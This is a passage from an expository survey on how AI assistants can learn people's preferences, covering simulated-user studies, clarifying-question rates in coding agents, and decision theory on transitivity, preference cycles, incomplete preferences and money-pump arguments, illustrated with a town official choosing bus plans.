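Wang and colleagues tested this on simulated users of an assistant that books trips, orders goods and schedules meetings. Each user had 27 attributes, about half of them hidden at the start. Over 20 tasks, the users had 576 hidden preferences that were worth learning and not too burdensome to ask about. Of these, 198 were worth learning only because they would be used repeatedly. The assistant learned 10 of the 198 with a rule based only on the current task, and 159 with the new method.

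The overall benefit was much smaller. The table shows averages over the first ten tasks for 180 users, with each task worth at most 1.

| How the assistant chooses questions | Questions asked | Utility after costs |
|---|---|---|
| Asks nothing | 0 | 6.29 |
| Asks everything | 13.5 | 4.92 |
| Asks what a language model ranks as most worth knowing | 11.3 | 5.63 |
| Considers only the current task | 2.0 | 6.66 |
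| Considers expected later tasks | 3.7 | 6.76 |
| Knows the answers and future tasks in advance | 2.1 | 7.06 |

The difference of 0.09 between the two practical rules could be due to chance (p = 0.06 after correction for multiple tests). It was larger, at 0.26, over 20 tasks among the 120 users who had at least one repeated-use preference. Asking nothing was better than either asking everything or relying on the language model to judge what is important.

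The last row suggests that good questions need not come early. Over 20 tasks, the assistant with perfect foresight learned only 89 of the 198 preferences, each no earlier than the first task that used it. It could wait until the user booked a flight to ask about seats, as long as it considered later flights when deciding whether to ask. Forecasting future tasks brought no measurable improvement over giving every type of task equal weight. All the language-model parts ran on one small model, Qwen3-8B, so a stronger model might forecast better.

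The calculation also assumes that a stored answer stays true. Suppose the preference in the example above has a one in five chance of changing between uses, and an outdated answer is worth nothing. The expected gain over four uses then falls from 0.20 to 0.148, and the question is no longer worth asking.

### What simulated users can show

These experiments depend on simulated users. Researchers know exactly what a simulated user wants, so they can measure how much each question helped, and they can test every model with the same user. Tests of the newest models also use simulated users. *SWE-Clar* (2026) gives GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and seven other models 100 software projects with incomplete requirements, and GPT-5.6 Luna acts as client, supervisor and judge.

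A simulated user has only the preferences in its script. The simulated users in Li and colleagues' and Wang and colleagues' tests have a definite value for every relevant attribute, so these tests cannot show what happens when a person has no settled view. *ACCORD* includes newly formed preferences, but these are also in the script from the beginning, and the simulator withholds them until the assistant mentions the right feature. A second check compares every reply with the script and makes the simulator try again, up to five times, if the two disagree. This reduces noise in the scores by removing the inconsistency that makes real people hard to question.

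It isn't clear whether using simulated users makes the tests too easy or too hard. Real users get tired, misunderstand questions and change their minds, but they also volunteer information and complain when something is wrong, which Li and colleagues' simulated users never do.

### Which wishes about being questioned settle

*Elicitive User Interfaces* (Kim, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that generates interactive pages, such as lessons and planners, and places questions, rough sketches and alternatives inside them. Twelve people used it for three tasks each and together responded to 139 of the 330 prompts they saw. In 63% of the cases they rated, they said the preference arose only when they saw the prompt. In *ACCORD*, such preferences make up 7% of those listed for shopping and 16% of those listed for travel. These percentages aren't strictly comparable with the 63%, because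 people may have fewer ready-made views on page layout than on flights, and a prompt may itself suggest the preference it brings out.

People rated the prompts they ignored about as welcome as those they used (3.97 and 3.98 out of 5). Some liked being able to confirm that the page was already fine. A system that treats every ignored question as unwanted would therefore misjudge what people want.

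Kim and colleagues found no page designs that people chose consistently, though only six pairs of choices were similar enough to compare. People's preferences about being questioned were more consistent, and how receptive someone was to questions in the first two sessions predicted how receptive they were in the third. Kim and colleagues also report that differences between people explained 43% of the variation in how welcome the questions felt, while differences between tasks explained 4%. Neither figure was statistically significant, and grouping 36 sessions by 12 people would explain about 31% of the variation by chance alone.

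Three of the twelve then used the program for their own work over three to four days, in six or seven sessions each. Several of the six preferences the researchers tracked had settled by the second session. Preferences about how finished a page should look when the program asks about it kept changing, as late as the fifth session for one person and the seventh for another. Whether people wanted to respond to a rough sketch depended on what it showed. Earlier sessions helped predict how a person would feel about a question, but barely helped predict whether they would answer it. From the fourth session, the program also used what it had learned to choose its questions, so some of the later stability may reflect its choice of questions. These findings are only suggestive because they come from three people.

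### How often deployed assistants ask

The best records of real use come from programming. Anthropic analysed 500,000 interactive sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, according to a figure caption that MarketNews reproduces. The software company Cosmic reports that, on the most complex goals, the agent stopped to ask in 16.4% of turns and people interrupted it in 7.1%. Darwin AI's *How much freedom do we give AI agents* lists the agent's most common reasons for stopping as offering a choice between approaches (35%), gathering diagnostic information (21%) and clarifying a vague request (13%), so not all of the stops were about preferences.

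Clarifying questions are much rarer in independent logs. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers up to September 2026. Claude Code asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, and users interrupted it slightly more often. Part of the gap must come from the mix of tasks, because Anthropic's 16.4% is for the hardest goals only. Agents in *SWE-chat* also asked more often when the user wanted code written (6.8% of turns) than when the user wanted it explained or tested (2.7%). The developers had chosen to publish their sessions, and *AgentLogs* (2026) points out that collecting sessions this way covers only a few hundred repositories and favours successful work.

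Asking few questions may be reasonable, since many questions aren't worth the interruption. Users pushed back after about 46% of prompts, but that figure includes bug reports, and asking about preferences wouldn't have prevented those bugs.

Baumann and colleagues also had a model classify how users behaved in each session. Users changed their goal partway through in 4.6% of the sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the code, and in 8.0% of the others. The model agreed with human labels only 69% of the time, so these rates are approximate. The most common type of user kept the same goal and corrected the details. Some of those corrections must have come from preferences the user had all along but hadn't stated, and others from preferences the user formed on seeing the code, but the logs don't show which were which.

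## Transitivity: what it secures and how to learn without it

A person can follow a simple rule without making a mistake and still have preferences that form a cycle. Suppose the town official picks the faster of two bus plans unless the slower one's coverage score is more than five points higher. Plan A is the fastest, followed by B and then C. A's coverage is 4.5 points below B's, so she prefers A to B. B's coverage is 3.5 points below C's, so she prefers B to C. But A's coverage is 8 points below C's, so she prefers C to A.

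No utility function fits these preferences, because it would need u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A). If preferences over a finite list of options are complete and transitive, a utility function always exists. One such function scores each option by the number of options it is at least as good as, counting itself. If x ≽ y, then by transitivity x is at least as good as everything that y is at least as good as, so x scores at least as high. If x ≻ y, then x's count also includes x, which y's does not, so x scores higher. In the official's cycle every plan scores 2, so the scores don't reflect any of her three preferences.

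Transitivity also saves questions. With 100 options and correct answers, a knockout tournament finds the best one in 99 comparisons, because whatever beats an option also beats everything that option has beaten. Without transitivity, the person may prefer an option eliminated earlier to the final winner, and the elicitor may have to ask about all 4,950 pairs. The order of the questions can also decide the result. If the official first compares two of the three bus plans and then the winner with the third, the third plan always wins.

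### The money pump

The usual argument that cyclic preferences are irrational is the money pump, which Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes published in 1955. Suppose the town has plan A, and the official would pay $100 to act on any of her preferences. A contractor offers to replace A with C for $100, then C with B for another $100, then B with A for another $100. She accepts each offer, so the town has plan A again and $300 less, and the contractor can repeat the offers.

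One reply is that she should foresee this. If she knows about all three offers, she knows that accepting B will lead her to buy A. She prefers C to A, so she refuses the second offer. If that ends the trading, she has paid $100 once, for a plan she prefers to the original.

But foresight does not protect the official from every pump. Johan Gustafsson and Wlodek Rabinowicz described one in 2020 that relies on it. In a bus-plan version, the contractor offers to build A immediately for a $100 fee. If she declines, she can take B for free or wait, and if she waits, she can choose A or C for free. She knows she would then choose C, which she likes less than B, so she would take B if she declined the first offer. She prefers A to B even with the fee, so she pays $100 for A, which she could have had for free by waiting.

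She could still avoid the loss by deciding at the start to wait for the free A and sticking to that decision, but then she must turn down C at the last step, although she prefers it. This works if she can refuse a trade that looks good on its own, but not if an adviser or program carries out every swap she says she prefers.

Another reply is that her preferences are not cyclic, because what counts as an option depends on the alternatives. Choosing A over C means leaving villages without a bus when a plan to serve them was available, which is less true of choosing A over B. If "A instead of C" and "A instead of B" are different options, the cycle disappears. But any cycle can be removed this way. If all such distinctions were allowed, transitivity would rule nothing out, and the elicitor could no longer use one comparison to predict another. The philosopher John Broome therefore allows them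 only where the difference gives the person a reason to prefer one version to the other.

Even if the money-pump argument succeeds, it shows only that someone with cyclic preferences can lose money if they keep trading. Experiments are needed to find out whether people have such preferences.

### Transitivity when answers vary

People often answer the same question differently on different occasions, so researchers state transitivity in terms of probabilities. Let P(x, y) be the probability that the principal picks x over y, and let δ(x, y) = P(x, y) − 1/2. The first three conditions below apply whenever P(x, y) and P(y, z) are both at least 1/2. For each condition, the last column gives probabilities that break it, in the order P(x, y), P(y, z), P(x, z).

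| Condition | Formula | Meaning | Broken by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | δ(x, z) ≥ 0 | She also picks x over z at least half the time | 80%, 70%, 40% |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | δ(x, z) ≥ max(δ(x, y), δ(y, z)) | The choice between x and z is at least as clear as either of the others | 80%, 70%, 60% |
| Stochastic triangle inequality | δ(x, z) ≤ δ(x, y) + δ(y, z) | The choice between x and z is no clearer than the other two combined | 51%, 51%, 100% |
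| Condorcet winner | δ(x*, y) ≥ 0 for every y | Some option x* wins or ties against every other | 80%, 70%, 40% |

The Bradley–Terry model satisfies all four. An official with w = 0.6 picks A over B 57% of the time, B over C 79% and A over C 83%. A Condorcet winner can exist even if the options it beats form a cycle. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that when preferences have no ties, there must be a cycle if there is no Condorcet winner.

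A cycle in someone's answers is weak evidence of a cycle in their preferences. If the official with w = 0.6 answers each of the three questions once, her answers form a cycle 15% of the time, purely through error. Someone who tosses a coin for each answer produces a cycle 25% of the time. Researchers therefore have to ask the same person the same questions many times.

### Tversky's gambles

The best-known experiment of this kind is in Amos Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). He used five gambles, in which the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24 while the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00. He showed each gamble as a wheel with a shaded sector, so people could not read off the exact chance. Tversky expected people to ignore the small difference in chance between neighbouring gambles and take the larger prize. The difference between the first and last gambles was easy to see,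 so he expected people choosing between those two to take the better chance. The official's rule for bus plans works in the same way.

Tversky screened 18 students and kept the eight who leaned towards this pattern. Each then compared every pair 20 times. He concluded that most of the eight violated weak stochastic transitivity. In 1985 Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne showed that his statistical test was wrong for this kind of hypothesis. With a corrected test, only one of the eight had a significant violation.

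Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, objected to the criterion itself. A person might have a transitive ranking on every occasion, but not always the same one. Suppose the official ranks the plans A, B, C a third of the time, B, C, A a third of the time, and C, A, B otherwise. She then picks A over B, B over C, and C over A two-thirds of the time each. This violates weak stochastic transitivity, although she never has a cyclic preference. Any single ranking can agree with at most two of those three choices, so a mixture of rankings must satisfy

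P(A, B) + P(B, C) + P(C, A) ≤ 2.

Regenwetter and his co-authors applied this approach to Tversky's data, to results from more than 20 other studies, and to new choices by 18 people between similar gambles. Mixtures of transitive rankings could account for most of the data. Whether a person counts as transitive can therefore depend on whether a minority answer is treated as an error or as a sign of a different ranking. Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) applied both criteria to the participants in a brain-imaging study, *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, and criticised the study's index of intransitivity for not being based on a model of choice.

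The mixture test can also miss real cycles. Suppose the official's preferences follow the cycle A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A 60% of the time and the reverse cycle 40% of the time. Her preferences are never transitive, but each of the three probabilities is 60%, so the sum is only 1.8. Michael Birnbaum raised this kind of objection in 2011. Conversely, a person who finds two options incomparable may choose in a cycle without having a cyclic preference.

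Toyoda (2026) points out in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* that failing to find a violation is not evidence that preferences are transitive. His test instead assumes a violation until the data rule it out. Ruling one out takes many answers. With three options, even an official who never wavered would have to answer each question four times to pass at the usual 5% threshold, which is designed for much larger samples. His simulations use 100 to 900 comparisons of each pair.

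### Fitting a scale to a cycle

Suppose the official picks A over B 80% of the time, B over C 70%, and C over A 60%. These probabilities add up to 2.1, so no mixture of transitive rankings can produce them.

An elicitor who doesn't suspect this might ask about each pair equally often and fit a Bradley–Terry model. The fitted model reproduces each plan's overall share of wins. A wins 80% against B and 40% against C, an average of 60%. B wins 20% against A and 70% against C, while C wins 60% against A and 30% against B, so both average 45%. The model therefore ranks A first and ties B with C.

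| Comparison | Real probability | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 80% | 60% |
| B over C | 70% | 50% |
| A over C | 40% | 60% |

The elicitor recommends A, although the official would pick C over A 60% of the time. More data won't help if the elicitor keeps asking about the pairs in the same proportions. If it asks about A and C more than two and a half times as often as about each of the other pairs, C comes first instead. Pukdee and colleagues warn that fitted scores depend on the choice of pairs, and here the recommendation depends on it too.

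Another solution comes from game theory. Imagine two players who each name a plan, with the official's choice deciding the winner. Any single plan loses on average to another, but a player can choose at random. The von Neumann winner is a set of probabilities that wins at least half the time on average against every option, and John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that one exists. With three options in a cycle, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. The margins are 0.2 between B and C, 0.1 between C and A, and 0.3 between A and B, so A, B and C get probabilities of 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2. Against A, for example, this mixture wins

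(1/3 × 0.5) + (1/6 × 0.2) + (1/2 × 0.6) = 0.5,

counting A against itself as an even chance. The result is also 0.5 against B and against C. If one option beats all the others, it gets a probability of 1.

The guarantee holds only before the draw. The town has to build one network, and whichever plan the draw selects, the official usually prefers one of the others. Her gain over simply choosing A is modest, since A wins 40% of the time against C and the mixture wins 50%. The mixture makes more sense when the system chooses many times, as a search engine or a language model does.

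### Dueling bandits

The dueling bandit problem is a formal model of learning from repeated comparisons. In each round the learner picks two options, called arms, and observes which one the user prefers. Suk and Agarwal (2023), in *When Can We Track Significant Preference Shifts in Dueling Bandits?*, give search engines as an example. An engine can mix the results of two ranking methods in one list and count the clicks on each method's results, which is easier than asking users to score a whole list.

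If there is a Condorcet winner x*, the regret of a round in which the learner compares i with j is

[δ(x*, i) + δ(x*, j)] / 2.

Suppose A beats B 80% of the time and C 60% of the time. Comparing B with C then incurs a regret of (0.3 + 0.1)/2 = 0.2. Comparing A with itself incurs no regret but provides no information, so the learner has to accept some regret to find A. With K arms and T rounds, the best possible guarantee on total regret grows in proportion to √(KT). Suk and Agarwal note that this rate is the same whether the preferences satisfy both strong stochastic transitivity and the triangle inequality or only have a Condorcet winner. This holds only while preferences stay fixed, and the stronger conditions matter when a learner has to track changes.

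In the official's cycle no plan is a Condorcet winner, so this formula doesn't apply and the learner needs another target. A is the Borda winner, the option with the highest average share of wins. All three plans tie for Copeland winner, the option that beats the most others. Of these targets, only the von Neumann winner guarantees an even chance against every plan.

### Training a language model as a game

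To train a language model on human comparisons, developers usually fit a Bradley–Terry score to replies and then train the model to produce high-scoring ones. If the three plans were replies to one request, the model would learn to favour A. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, which first appeared in December 2023, Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed looking for the game solution instead. Gokul Swamy and colleagues followed in January 2024 with a simpler method in which the model competes against itself.

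These methods learn the probability that people prefer one reply to another directly, without giving each reply a score. They then look for a policy π, a set of probabilities over replies, that does as well as possible against its toughest opponent:

max over π, min over π′ of P(π, π′).

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, describe a common way of finding it. Each round multiplies the probability of each reply y by exp(η · P(y, π)), then rescales the results to add up to 1. Here P(y, π) is how often y wins against the current policy π, and η sets the step size. If the policy starts with a third on each bus plan, A wins 57% of the time against it and the other two win 47%. With η = 1, A's share rises to 36%. As A becomes more common, C does better because it beats A, and then B does better because it beats C. The policy can keep circling, but its average over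 many rounds approaches 1/3 for A, 1/6 for B and 1/2 for C if the steps are small enough. Huang and colleagues prove a result of this kind for the average policy. Their experiments run for only three rounds and test the latest policy, so we can infer little from the theorem about the models they tested.

Their own method combines a score for each reply with a separate cyclic part. This is easiest to see in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. For the official's cycle, the scores of A, B and C are 0.33, −0.18 and −0.15, and the cyclic part adds 0.88 to the log-odds of A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A. The cyclic part is larger than any difference between the scores, so a method that keeps only the scores loses most of the information.

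### Cycles in human comparison data

Developers usually pool comparisons from many people, and pooling can create cycles that no individual's preferences contain. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) illustrates this with three raters who each have a transitive ranking of three answers. If a large crowd's rankings were completely random, majority votes over three answers would form a cycle about 9% of the time, and with many more answers a cycle would be almost certain. Real rankings are not random, because people agree that some answers are bad.

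The largest recent test suggests that cycles have little effect on pooled votes. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous replies. Models that can represent cycles reduced the error in predicting new votes by at most 0.02% compared with Bradley–Terry, and did worse on pairs of language models they had not seen. But the votes cover many people and prompts, so cycles within one person or one prompt could cancel out.

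Bradley–Terry did underestimate how often a stronger model beats a weaker, related one. Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their decisive votes, while their results against other models implied 60.3%. Bakshi and colleagues found the same pattern across related models, possibly because people judge similar models by the few details that differ. This pattern violates the Bradley–Terry formula without creating a cycle, and correcting for it moved no model more than three places on the leaderboard.

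Huang and colleagues report better results from adding a part that models cycles to a Bradley–Terry score. Accuracy on RewardBench 2, which tests how well a system identifies the best of several replies, rose from 55.9% to 57.6% with one base model and from 70.1% to 71.0% with another. But they found signs that the cyclic part had captured some ordinary ranking information, so the gain may not come from cycles. They knew that cycles were present in only one test, which used artificial ones.

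Language models acting as judges sometimes produce cycles. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) found non-transitive judgements by GPT-4-Turbo on 4% to 8% of instructions and by GPT-3.5-Turbo on 21% to 23%, close to the 25% that coin tosses would give. Part of the cause was a bias towards replies in a particular position. When the researchers showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results over all the instructions, no cycles remained among the 20 models that GPT-4-Turbo compared. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) found rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. These are all older models, and their rates don't show how often people's own judgements form cycles.

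Some collections of human preferences cannot be used to answer that question because of how they were built. Jahan and colleagues' collection of 1.3 million comparisons draws heavily on Reddit and Stack Exchange, where a comment counts as preferred if it came later but has a higher vote score. Scores and dates each put comments in a single order, so comparisons based on them can never form a cycle. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a different obstacle, a procedure that corrects labels that create cycles, or gives them less weight, before fitting a Bradley–Terry model.

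An elicitor who wants to know about one principal therefore has to ask that principal. For three bus plans, this takes only one more question than finding the best plan, but a single round of answers reveals little. The official with the 80%, 70% and 60% probabilities gives cyclic answers 36% of the time, compared with 15% for the transitive official with w = 0.6. A cycle therefore multiplies the odds that the principal is the cyclic official by only 2.4, so the elicitor would have to repeat the questions to be reasonably sure.

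## Utility theory without completeness

If the town official cannot rank two plans, the methods described so far can record this only as near indifference. Robert Aumann developed the first utility theory that lets a person leave options unranked, in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962). He called completeness perhaps the most questionable of the axioms. The others also describe real people inaccurately, but he found completeness hard to accept even as a standard for how people ought to choose. Some comparisons involve situations that a person will never face, and others are too complex for an honest answer. A person may also have only a rough answer. She might prefer cocoa to a lottery with a 75% chance of coffee and a 25% chance of tea, and prefer the lottery to cocoa if the chances are reversed, but be unwilling to name the chance at which her preference switches. Aumann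 doubted that rationality requires her to name one.

### A set of utility functions

Suppose the official's weight on speed is no more definite than the range 0.3 to 0.7, so she has no exact figure to reveal.

| Plan | Worth if w = 0.3 | Worth if w = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3.4 | 6.6 |
| B | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| C | 6.6 | 3.4 |

She prefers one plan to another if it is at least as good at both ends of the range and better at one end. Each plan's utility is linear in w, so a plan that is at least as good at both ends is also at least as good everywhere between them. She has no preference between any two of the three plans, but her preferences still settle many other choices. She would give up a point of speed for more than 2.33 points of coverage, and would not give it up for less than 0.43. Moving from A to B gains 1.29 points of coverage for each point of speed lost, which falls between the two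 rates.

Dubra and colleagues proved that this kind of example is completely general. If preferences over lotteries satisfy transitivity, independence and a suitable form of continuity, then there is a set U of utility functions such that

x ≽ y exactly when the expected utility of x is at least that of y for every u in U.

The converse also holds, and the theorem covers any finite list of options and many infinite ones. Von Neumann and Morgenstern conceded in 1944 that a person may not always be able to decide between two options, and they mentioned a similar idea, a "many-dimensional vector concept of utility", but never worked it out.

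The proof is geometric. By independence, a preference between two lotteries depends only on the difference between them, so we can draw each preference as an arrow from the worse lottery to the better one. Transitivity and independence ensure that adding two arrows, or stretching one, gives another improvement. The arrows therefore fill a cone, and continuity ensures that the cone includes its boundary. Any cone of this kind is the overlap of half-spaces, each corresponding to one utility function. If preferences are complete, the cone is itself a half-space (unless the person is indifferent between everything), and a single function is enough. The official's cone has two sides, one for w = 0.3 and one for w = 0.7.

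The continuity axiom has to change, because the usual version requires the principal to have an exact point of indifference. Suppose a standard gamble offers either a perfect plan, which scores ten on both speed and coverage, or a useless one, which scores zero on both. The official prefers plan A to the gamble when the chance of the perfect plan is below 34%, and prefers the gamble when it is above 66%. In between she has no preference, and she is not indifferent at any chance. Dubra and colleagues instead require that if she weakly prefers each lottery in one converging sequence to the corresponding lottery in another, she also weakly prefers the first sequence's limit to the second's.

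Two sets U of utility functions represent the same preferences exactly when they become identical after adding to each all weighted sums of its functions with non-negative weights, all constants, and all limits of these. For the official, the two functions at w = 0.3 and w = 0.7 represent the same preferences as the whole range between them, so an elicitor has to learn two numbers instead of one. U doesn't assign probabilities to the weights, so 0.5 is no more her true weight than 0.35.

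Aumann had used a single utility function, with a weaker link to preference. If the official prefers x to y, x has the higher utility, but a higher utility doesn't mean that she prefers it. Any weight strictly between 0.3 and 0.7 gives a function of this kind. With w = 0.5, for instance, plan B scores 5.5 and plan A scores 5, although she has no preference between them. An elicitor who maximises such a function will never recommend a plan when the official prefers another available one, but cannot tell from the scores which pairs of plans she has not ranked. Aumann (1964) later reported that one of his original theorems was false as stated. It holds when a finite number of linear functions define the preferences, as two functions do here.

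Evren (2012) points out in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations* that some functions in the full set can rate two options equally even though the person prefers one of them. For the official, a plan scoring 6 for speed and 8 for coverage is better than A at every weight below 0.7, but at 0.7, the edge of the set, both are worth 6.6. An elicitor who used only that weight might recommend A.

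A second difficulty arises if plan B is worth only 4.9. At every weight, either A or C is then better than B, so B maximises none of her utility functions. Yet neither A nor C is better than B at every weight, so she prefers neither to B. If she could toss a coin between A and C, which is worth 5 at any weight, she would prefer the toss to B. Evren shows that when blends like this are available, and each function in the set respects all her strict preferences, the options she might reasonably choose are exactly those that maximise some function in the set.

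### Uncertain beliefs and the status quo

A person can also be unable to rank options because she has no exact view of how likely something is. Bewley (2002), in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, which first circulated in 1986, represents her beliefs as a set of probability distributions. She prefers one option to another only if its expected utility is higher under every distribution in the set.

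Suppose the official would gain 3 points from a new bus network if the town builds a housing estate and lose 2 points if it doesn't. If she can only say that the chance of the estate being built is between 30% and 60%, her expected gain lies between −0.5 and 1, so she has no preference between the new network and the old one. She would also pay no more than $30 for a ticket that pays $100 if the estate is built, and would sell one for no less than $60.

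Bewley adds a rule for such cases, which he calls inertia. People keep the status quo unless they prefer the alternative, so the official keeps the old network. Someone with a single estimate of 45% would expect to gain 0.25 points and would switch. Bewley hoped the rule would help explain why people rarely bet on their disagreements, why some kinds of insurance have no market and why wages are rigid.

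He claims only that inertia is compatible with rationality, not that rationality requires it. The rule also depends on a status quo, which a town building its first bus network doesn't have. If the elicitor decides which plan counts as the default, the elicitor may in effect be choosing the plan.

In Bewley's model, indecision also doesn't depend on the size of the stakes. Hill (2016), in *Incomplete preferences and confidence*, gives the example of a person who has seen fifteen balls drawn from an urn, nine of them black. She might accept a bet that wins $15 if the next ball is black and loses $10 if it is white, yet be undecided about one that wins $1.5 million or loses $1 million. If her utility is linear in money, Bewley's model rules this out, because the second bet is the first multiplied by 100,000. In Hill's model, she needs more confidence in her beliefs to form a preference when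 more is at stake. Hill assumes that she is sure of her utilities, but the official might likewise need more confidence in her weight on speed when the stakes are higher. If so, a range estimated from questions about a single bus stop might be too narrow for choosing the whole network.

### The small-improvement test

Someone who is indifferent between two options and someone who cannot rank them may both shrug when asked to choose. A small improvement to one option can distinguish the two cases. If the official were indifferent between A and B, any improvement to B, however small, would make her prefer the improved B to A. This follows from transitivity, because the improved B is better than the old B, which is as good as A.

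Suppose the improved B is worth 6. She prefers it to the original B, which is worth 5.5, but she still has no preference between it and plan A, which is worth anything from 3.4 to 6.6. She was therefore not indifferent between A and the original B, because if she had been, she would prefer the improved B to A.

An elicitor could also measure how wide the gap is by raising the value of B until she prefers it to A, which happens at 6.6, and then lowering it until she prefers A, which happens at 3.4. Since A is worth 1 + 8w, these two values correspond to the range of 0.3 to 0.7 for w. They may be harder to find in practice, because a person who can't name one switching point may not be able to name two.

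The test establishes incompleteness only if preferences are transitive. A person who can't notice half a point when comparing A with B might be indifferent between A and either version of B, yet prefer the improved B to the original when she sees them side by side. Her preferences are then complete, but her indifference is not transitive. *Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2025) identifies the small-improvement argument as one of three related arguments and works out which rationality conditions each needs to reveal incompleteness. It adds that failing such a test need not make rational choice impossible, and arguably does so only if the preferences are complete.

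Observed choices are weaker evidence than honest reports of having no preference because, as Bewley argues, we cannot tell indifference from incomparability from choices alone. People also make errors when choosing. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an official who was exactly indifferent between A and B would still pick A over the improved B 38% of the time. Experimenters have tried several ways to address this, including letting people postpone the choice.

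### What a gap means for asking again

In *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* (2016), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson discusses someone who compares a career as a clarinettist with one in law. It seems reasonable for her not to judge either career at least as good as the other. Philosophers disagree about what such a gap in preferences is, and their views have different implications for whether an elicitor should repeat the question.

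| View | What is true of A and B | What asking again can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Incommensurability (Joseph Raz, 1986) | Neither is better and they are not equally good, so reasons leave the choice open | She can make a new choice, but a different answer is not a correction |
| Parity (Ruth Chang, 2002) | They are comparable, but "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal | She can confirm that they are on a par, or commit herself to one |
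| Vagueness (John Broome, 1997) | It is indeterminate which is better, as it can be indeterminate whether a man is bald | She can make her standard more precise, but other ways of doing so would give other answers |
| Ignorance | One is better for her, or they are equal, and she doesn't know which | More thought or information should bring her closer to the answer |

Only the last view fits the usual practice of asking repeatedly and averaging the replies. If the official picks A on six days and B on four, an elicitor using the Bradley–Terry model would conclude that A is worth about 0.4 points more to her. On Raz's view, her choices are not evidence of such a difference, because her reasons were the same every day and never determined which she should choose.

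Chang's view suggests offering "on a par" as an answer. She later argued that people can resolve hard choices by committing to an option, which gives them a reason they didn't have before. If so, a person may give a firm answer the second time because they were asked the first time. If vagueness is the right account, the ends of the official's range are probably blurred as well, and 0.3 and 0.7 are just convenient cutoffs.

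Repeating the question doesn't easily reveal which view is correct. If the official settles on A after a week of thought, she may have discovered a preference, made her standard more precise, or simply committed herself to A. In all three cases, a set of utility functions can represent her earlier answers.

### The case for completeness

The main argument for completeness is another money pump. Suppose the town has plan A, and a contractor offers to replace it with B for free. The official doesn't prefer A to B, so she may accept. The contractor then offers to bring back A for $100. If the fee is too small to make her prefer keeping B, she may accept again, leaving the town with its original plan and $100 less.

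This is less damaging than the pump for cyclic preferences, because she could equally well refuse either offer. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), Gustafsson accepts that such a scheme is unattractive to the contractor, who may end up only swapping A for B. He argues that the official should still refuse the first offer, because accepting it could leave her with something she likes less than A but nothing she likes more.

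He then builds a second pump that exploits this caution. The official knows from the start that the contractor will make these four offers, that accepting any of them ends the process, and that she keeps A for free if she declines them all.

1. Keep A and pay $100.
2. Keep A and pay $200.
3. Get B for free.
4. Get B and pay $100.

She reasons backwards from the last offer. At the fourth offer, she could reasonably choose either A for free or B for $100. Declining the third offer might therefore leave her paying $100 for B, and could not get her anything she prefers to B for free. She is cautious, so she would accept it. At the second offer, her choice is then in effect between A for $200 and B for free. She prefers neither to the other, so she might pay the $200. Declining the first offer therefore risks paying $200 for A instead of $100, with no chance of an outcome she prefers to A for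 $100, so she accepts and pays $100 for a plan she could have kept for free.

Under Bewley's rule, the official would keep A unless she preferred an offer to it. She prefers none of the offers to A, so the rule avoids both pumps. But she would also never move from A to B, even when she had no objection.

A less restrictive policy is to never take an option worse than one she has already turned down. In the first pump, she may accept B, but after giving up a free A, she will not pay $100 for A. In the second, she will not pay $200 for A after declining it at $100, or pay for B after declining it for free. She can therefore wait safely, and ends up with either A or B at no cost.

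Gustafsson's argument excludes this policy by assuming that a rational choice depends only on the options still available. After the first swap, she can no longer get A for free, so he regards the free A as a sunk cost that should not affect whether she now chooses B or A for $100. *There are no coherence theorems*, a 2023 post by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, argues that money-pump arguments depend on an assumption that is probably false. Thornley was answering a common claim in AI safety that sufficiently advanced artificial agents will satisfy the axioms because they would otherwise pursue strategies that leave them worse off by their own standards. An agent that can remember the offers it has declined can avoid such losses without complete preferences.

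The policy is easier to defend here than a similar one would be for someone with cyclic preferences, who sometimes has to refuse an option that she prefers to everything else available. The official never has to take the worse of two options, because if the policy excludes an option for being worse than something she turned down, then by transitivity it also excludes anything worse than that option. (If it excludes every available option, she needs another rule, such as choosing any option that no other available option beats.) Since her preferences don't settle whether to choose B or A for $100, she loses nothing by her own standards if her past choices settle it.

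The policy requires a good memory, and if applied without limit, it could rule out a decent plan because of a better offer that lapsed years ago. Still, the money pump seems to be a weaker argument for completeness than for transitivity. An adviser who accepts every swap the official doesn't object to, and keeps no record of earlier swaps, could cost her money that she would never have lost herself.

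### Acting as if preferences were complete

Some critics reply that the policy makes her preferences complete in practice. After she swaps A for B and refuses to pay for A, she behaves just like an official with w = 0.5, who prefers B. If this always happened, an elicitor could wait for her first few choices and then fit a single weight.

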